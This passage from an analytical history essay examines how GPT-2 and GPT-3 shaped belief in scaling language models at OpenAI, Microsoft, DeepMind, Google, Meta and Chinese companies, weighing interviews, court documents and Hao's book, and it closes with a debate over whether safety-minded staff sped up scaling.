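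It matters what each builder or funder had seen, because someone who had tried a model privately hardly needed OpenAI's public warning to learn that it was good.

| Who | What they could see | What seems to have moved them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics at OpenAI | The full GPT-2, from inside | Its results | Later interviews |
| Bill Gates | A private demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 | Accounts conflict | Later interviews, court testimony |
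| Kevin Scott (Microsoft) | BERT, and probably OpenAI's private models | Google's lead in training large models | Email and memo from June 2019 |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | OpenAI's private models | The step up to GPT-3 | Interviews and testimony from 2023 on |
| DeepMind's leaders | Published work and a former OpenAI researcher's memo | GPT-3 | Later interviews |
| Leaders of Google, Meta and Chinese companies | Published work and their own models | ChatGPT | Later interviews |

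### Sceptics inside OpenAI

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) is the main source on how opinion shifted inside OpenAI. In *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), a Democracy Now! interview about the book, Hao said she had spent three days inside the company in 2019. OpenAI disliked the profile she wrote and refused to talk to her for three years, but many current and former employees liked it and talked to her for the book. Her sources were close to events, though they may not be typical of OpenAI's staff, since they liked an article that was critical of the company.

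According to Hao, many people at OpenAI had doubted what she calls the pure language hypothesis, the idea that a program could reach general intelligence by learning from language alone. GPT-2 made them reconsider, for much the same reason that Radford and colleagues gave in the technical paper. Better prediction had brought other abilities, so further improvement might bring more.

Outside specialists who read that paper were mostly unimpressed, but OpenAI's staff could use the full model and compare it with the lab's other projects. The robotics team kept having hardware trouble with a mechanical hand, and its progress was slow and expensive. GPT-2 had generally improved whenever its developers made it larger, which must have looked attractive by comparison.

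Dario Amodei had originally wanted a large language model to test human feedback. Hao reports that after GPT-2 he came to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, though probably not enough on its own. His original plan had required a much weaker belief in scale.

Amodei also recognised that larger models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had just described in public. He argued, and Sam Altman agreed, that OpenAI should therefore scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, because a longer lead over competitors would give it time to make the model safe. The danger they had warned about became part of their case for building the next model quickly and in private. They can hardly have learned from the warning that size worked, since they had the model itself.

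Even within OpenAI, researchers disagreed after GPT-2 about how much to scale up. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Many researchers doubted that this would work, and some preferred smaller steps as more scientific and predictable. Hao writes that until then people had considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. That figure is too low, since Nvidia used 512 for its 8.3-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2019, but 10,000 was still about twenty times as many.

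Amodei got his way with the support of three other leaders. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling Transformers, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. In Hao's account, only Sutskever's reason was mainly a belief about scale.

### Microsoft before the warning

Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with computing power since 2016, but by early 2018 its executives were losing interest. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission with Microsoft's help. In emails from around January 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had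 visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its warning between those dates, but the talks had already revived, so the announcement did not restart them. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say Scott reported to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, after a dinner with Altman in November 2018. Scott described the dinner at the trial, which GeekWire covered. At the dinner he learned that OpenAI was raising 500 million dollars through a new company that capped investors' profits, and that Reid Hoffman was investing in it.

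Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was also on Microsoft's board. In a 2022 message that Heath reprints, Altman called him "instrumental" in getting the first Microsoft deal done and said he had supported OpenAI when no one else would. Hoffman may have seen an early GPT-2, which OpenAI's staff were trying out that year. He was investing months before OpenAI issued its public warning, so he can't have been responding to it.

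### The demonstration to Gates

By Hao's account, Nadella and Scott favoured investing in OpenAI by early 2019, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. Gates had long since stopped running Microsoft but still advised its leaders. OpenAI's programs for playing the video game Dota 2 did not excite him, and he saw little use in its robotic hand. He wanted a program that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them, and so help with research.

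GPT-2 was nowhere near that. It could summarise a little and sort of answer questions. Some OpenAI researchers thought a larger model, trained on more data and on tasks closer to what Gates wanted, might win him over or at least neutralise him. A small group flew to Seattle in April 2019 and showed him an enlarged GPT-2. Hao writes that it swayed him just enough for the deal to go through.

The researchers acted on a belief in scale when they prepared this demonstration, since they expected a bigger model to impress Gates when the existing one would not. We can learn little from it about Gates's own view of scale, however, because the new model differed from GPT-2 in its training as well as its size. He was also judging a model that OpenAI had come to his city to show him and that nobody outside the company could use, rather than the public story.

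Nadella remembers Gates as much less persuaded. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, according to GeekWire, he testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build AI itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, quotes Nadella recalling that Gates told him, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars." Nadella also co-wrote an unpublished book on AI. The draft in Heath's column describes a dinner at Gates's house in August 2022 where Altman demonstrated GPT-4, and says that Gates had long wanted a capable AI assistant but had voiced scepticism about this way of making one.

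All three of these accounts come from Nadella, who looks more far-sighted if Gates was against the deal. Hao has been inconsistent too. In her book, the demonstration does little more than remove an obstacle, but she told Democracy Now! that Gates was "a big influence" who helped to convince Nadella once OpenAI's progress had impressed him. She was discussing Microsoft's entire 13 billion dollar investment, most of which it committed later, so she may have combined several decisions. Gates, the most famous person to see an enlarged GPT-2 in private, most likely softened his opposition in April 2019 without coming to believe in large language models.

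### Scott's worry about Google

The best evidence of Microsoft's thinking is an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Gates on 12 June 2019, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the investment would turn out. It became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as Confino reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admits that he had been "highly dismissive" of the leading AI laboratories while they competed over game-playing programs. He began to take them seriously when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

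His example was BERT. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own version of the larger model because its computers were inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it gained a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott saw that models like BERT had just raised Google Search by ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's sentence completions were getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

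Four months after GPT-2, Scott, a senior executive, plainly thought that the ability to train larger models was worth a great deal. He credited a model less than a quarter of GPT-2's size, which Google had released without warning of any danger. Most of the email's four pages are blacked out, and given the subject line, Scott presumably discussed OpenAI's own models somewhere in them. But Nadella forwarded it the same day to Amy Hood, the finance chief, as a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this", so the worry about Google was important.

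Later that month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the billion dollars. In the memo, which GeekWire describes, Scott wrote that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He argued that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked experienced people. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build.

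That last argument held even if Microsoft didn't share OpenAI's belief in scale, because the belief would keep OpenAI wanting more computers. The deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Hood expected the real money to come from Azure if OpenAI succeeded. According to Musk's lawyers, the board first approved two billion dollars, and Microsoft cut this to one billion, hoping the smaller sum would push OpenAI to sell something.

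GPT-2 probably mattered most to Microsoft's choice of partner. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on Transformers and large language models, the GPT series, more promising than other approaches. In mid-2019, GPT-2 was the main evidence of that promise. Fear of Google can explain why Microsoft wanted to catch up quickly, but without the GPT models, OpenAI would have had mainly a game-playing system and a robotic hand to offer.

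Nadella gave this testimony years after language models had succeeded, and his memory of the period is not always reliable. TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a summary of an interview with him on a technology talk show, describes Altman approaching him in 2019 with the paper on scaling laws. OpenAI published that paper in January 2020, six months after the investment. Altman could have shown him early results, but it is at least as likely that Nadella, or whoever summarised the interview, attributed a later argument to 2019.

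In a 2023 *Wired* interview quoted by OnMSFT, Nadella said he became "a believer" when OpenAI went "from GPT 2.5 to 3". He mentioned scaling effects and the model's unexpected skill at writing code. OpenAI never released a GPT 2.5, so he was describing something he had seen privately, perhaps an enlarged GPT-2 like the one Gates saw. By this account, Nadella came to believe fully in scale only after approving Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

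Nadella and Scott also had a legal interest in how they described the deal, since Microsoft was a defendant. GeekWire reported that Nadella, testifying in May 2026, described Microsoft as taking on enormous risk for a lab that nobody else would fund. A jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk's lawyers had chosen many of the exhibits to support their claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose and had no reason to look for documents about GPT-2's fame.

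### Did publicity bring in money?

Microsoft cared about OpenAI's publicity well before GPT-2. According to GeekWire, an internal presentation from August 2016 promised a "halo effect" for Azure. A year later, the executive Jason Zander thought that "the pop from someone like Sam and Elon" would help the business, though he would not take a heavy loss to get it. Scott wrote in early 2018 that OpenAI was quickly building credibility among AI researchers. At that point, OpenAI was known more for its founders and its game-playing systems than for its work on language.

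The warning may still have helped. A director who had read about GPT-2 in the newspaper would have needed less explanation of what OpenAI did, and might have found a large investment in it easier to defend. Executives asking for a billion dollars are unlikely to cite headlines as their reason, so their silence about the press coverage is weak evidence that it had no effect.

Connor Leahy's remark about the mystique of the withheld model comes closest to a founder crediting the publicity. He knew the model only from the public story and the smaller released versions. Even so, GPT-3 rather than GPT-2 prompted him and others to found EleutherAI.

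### DeepMind, Google, Meta and China

Belief in scale reached DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, partly through Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety team and joined DeepMind in October 2019. Soon afterwards, according to Hao, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for the pure language hypothesis and for scaling up language models. DeepMind's leaders therefore had a case for scale from someone who had seen OpenAI's private evidence, as well as everything OpenAI had published about GPT-2.

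GPT-3 convinced the laboratory to put more resources into the idea. Hao says Irving arrived at roughly the same time as GPT-3 opened to outside developers in June 2020, but the two events were about eight months apart. In that time, neither a public warning nor a colleague's argument seems to have had the effect that a much better model later had.

At Google, GPT-3 shocked researchers, who saw that OpenAI had beaten them with the Transformer, a Google invention. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Hao reports that the company's leaders did not act on his suggestion until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, asked for similar resources, but the leadership was not interested, so they had to scrape together their own. Yann LeCun disliked what he saw as OpenAI's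 bludgeon approach. In China, companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their existing research without giving up anything else.

Hao concludes that no other company, in Silicon Valley or China, put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. GeekWire reports that it had 100 million users within two months. Executives learned from this that huge numbers of people wanted to use such a program, which they could not have learned from GPT-2 or from scaling laws.

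These accounts depend on one book, and its account of Google needs qualifying. Google had published an 11-billion-parameter model in 2019 and announced PaLM, which was larger than GPT-3, more than six months before ChatGPT. Scott's email shows that Google was already using language models in Search and Gmail in mid-2019. Hao must mean that Google had not yet reorganised the company around such models, which is true but separate from whether its staff believed in scale. Executives could accept that larger models would be better and still doubt that anyone would pay for them. The date when a company committed its money therefore shows only that its executives believed in scale by then, and they may have believed it earlier.

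### Did safety-minded staff speed up scaling?

Several of the people who issued the warning also built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so some critics in the AI safety movement blame them for accelerating what they feared. Four of Anthropic's seven original founders, including Amodei, also worked on the scaling-laws paper, which showed competitors how much they could gain from larger models. The critics add that GPT-2 helped secure the Microsoft money that paid for GPT-3, and that human feedback later made such models pleasant enough to sell. They guess that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years early as a result.

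The critics argue that the models and technical papers, more than the warning, drew competitors towards scale. In their view, talk of danger mainly helped the staff see themselves, and appear to others, as the careful people who ought to lead.

The usual reply is that somebody else would soon have done the same. The evidence supports this well for the next step in size after GPT-2. Nvidia and Microsoft both built much larger models within a year, and Scott's email suggests that fear of Google would have pushed Microsoft in that direction anyway. But both companies had GPT-2 as one of their examples, so their models are not wholly independent evidence.

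The reply is much weaker for GPT-3, which was ten times larger than Microsoft's model. Building it meant committing 10,000 processors to a single model whose value many OpenAI researchers doubted. Hao's evidence suggests that the leaders of DeepMind, Google and Meta were not preparing to do that before they saw the result. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without explaining exactly what the technology would look like and what it was for. Google later built PaLM at that scale, but it had GPT-3's example to follow.

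OpenAI might have made the attempt without its safety staff, since Sutskever believed in scaling and Altman wanted a bold project. But according to Hao, Amodei insisted on the largest possible step while others argued for gradual ones. If that is right, he probably influenced the speed of scaling more than its direction.

OpenAI's staff also defended moving quickly because they worried about a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while developers hold back, so that someone can later scale up very suddenly. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and helped to invent training from human feedback, later judged that this effect had been real. He guessed that it outweighed the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed, though he was assessing a course that he and his colleagues had taken. Critics answer that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them,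 and that Microsoft built new data centres partly to serve OpenAI.

Amodei's plan also depended on OpenAI withholding its larger models for a while, but the company opened GPT-3 to selected developers within weeks of publishing the paper. According to Hao, Amodei's group came to feel that Altman had made the decision in advance while letting them think they still had a say, and they began to discuss leaving. One of them told Hao that they had to move quickly because scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, and a new company that waited too long would never be able to afford it.
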